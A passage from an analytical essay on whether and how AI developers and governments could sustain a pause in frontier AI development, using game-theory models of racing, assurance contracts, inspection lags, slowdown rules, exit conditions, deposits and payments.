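The threat to resume must be believable too. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a government that discovers cheating may do better to keep waiting than to join the race, and in that case inspections don't deter cheating. In a version of the model with that level of risk, a pause is enforceable only from 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, until 10.4 months.

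### Who moves first

A threshold helps a pause most at the start, if the rivals are in an assurance game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show when two states are in this position in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, each state either pauses or races to build superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, which ruins both states. They measure the harm from that disaster relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

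The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Its entries are the costs of disaster that lead to each outcome.

| Front-runner's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Front-runner pauses, other races | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
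| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

An assurance contract changes the outcome only in the fourth column, where each state will pause if it expects the other to. Further left, at least one state wants to race even if the other pauses. In the last column, both pause without a contract. Roussel and colleagues associate near-equal rivals with racing, but on these numbers equality also allows a joint pause at the lowest cost of disaster, 1.6, because neither state is far enough behind to want to race while the other pauses. Equality also gives the widest range in which a conditional pledge can work.

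If American and Chinese developers are only months apart, a pause should be easier to start but harder to maintain, because near-equals have the least time to respond to a secret advance.

The fourth column also shows why a stated threshold is better than general goodwill. Racing remains an equilibrium in both models even when a pause is possible, so developers need something to make them all switch at once. A contract that names the members and the starting date does that, and a developer gives up little by signing until everyone necessary has signed. The contract has few members, and small laboratory groups did well when every member had to take part.

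The same contract can mislead people about how safe they are. The risk to the other seven households ends when the eighth pledges, whereas developers start to risk losing their lead when the last one signs a pause. Newspapers would probably report the last signature as the solution, even though inspectors would only be starting work. A company can also win praise for a promise it never expects to have to keep. If one necessary developer is certain to refuse, any of the others can promise to stop for ten years without having to do so.

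### Changing the design

Developers could slow down instead of stopping. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Companies can take such steps without a threshold, and rivals can match them in proportion. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

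How a leader slows down matters as well as how much. In Gan's model, a follower that relies mostly on copying can't overtake a leader that keeps even about 1% of its computing power on capabilities research, compared with 50% at full speed. But when the follower races, a rule that makes researchers use an older model raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, and a ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Giving 5% of computing power to capabilities research and 25% to safety throughout lowers the chance to 41%. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short version of the older-model rule, so the ranking is worth checking in other models before a 90-day wait becomes law.

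Short renewable terms limit how long cheating can go unnoticed, if members renew only after a full inspection. In the staying example, a term of 12 periods or less would be short enough. But members have less reason to honour a term they expect to be the last, which is why even a 2% chance per period of the pause ending cuts the tolerable detection lag from 12 periods to 8. Developers may also spend the final months preparing to restart at full speed.

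A pause also needs a rule for ending well. Finke looked at eight international agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified when it had done its job and should lapse. They mostly say how a dissatisfied member can leave. He compares the possible conditions for lifting a cap on the computing power used in training:

- A fixed date is easy to verify but says little about whether AI has become safer.
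- Expert agreement that the world is prepared would say more, but governments may not accept the experts' judgement.
- A period without AI accidents is weak evidence, because the cap itself may have prevented them, and someone who wants to keep the cap could cause an accident.

He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If the members can't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw on four months' notice. That is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started building one.

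Five years is much longer than Gan's 18.9 months, but the two proposals restrict different things. Under Finke's cap, AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms, so members would have less to gain by breaking out. The notice period deals only with open withdrawal, which is the lesser danger because the other members can resume work the day they receive notice.

Deposits can make up for slow detection, up to a point. Suppose a fund pays members enough interest to compensate them for waiting, and keeps the deposit of anyone who cheats. In the staying example, a deposit of about 6 is enough if the others need 13 periods to notice cheating, but it must be about 72 if they need 24. The larger deposit exceeds ten periods of gains from staying, yet a laboratory that believes it is about to win the race would probably forfeit it.

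A sponsor could also offer a refund bonus. If the contract needed every listed developer, signing would then be a dominant strategy, and refusals would show who was blocking a pause. The bonus stops mattering once the pause begins, so to help members stay, the sponsor would have to pay them for as long as it lasted. A payment of 5 per period would raise the longest tolerable lag in the example from 12 periods to 17, even though a cheat would also collect it until the others noticed. Only a government could afford to make such payments to companies of this size.
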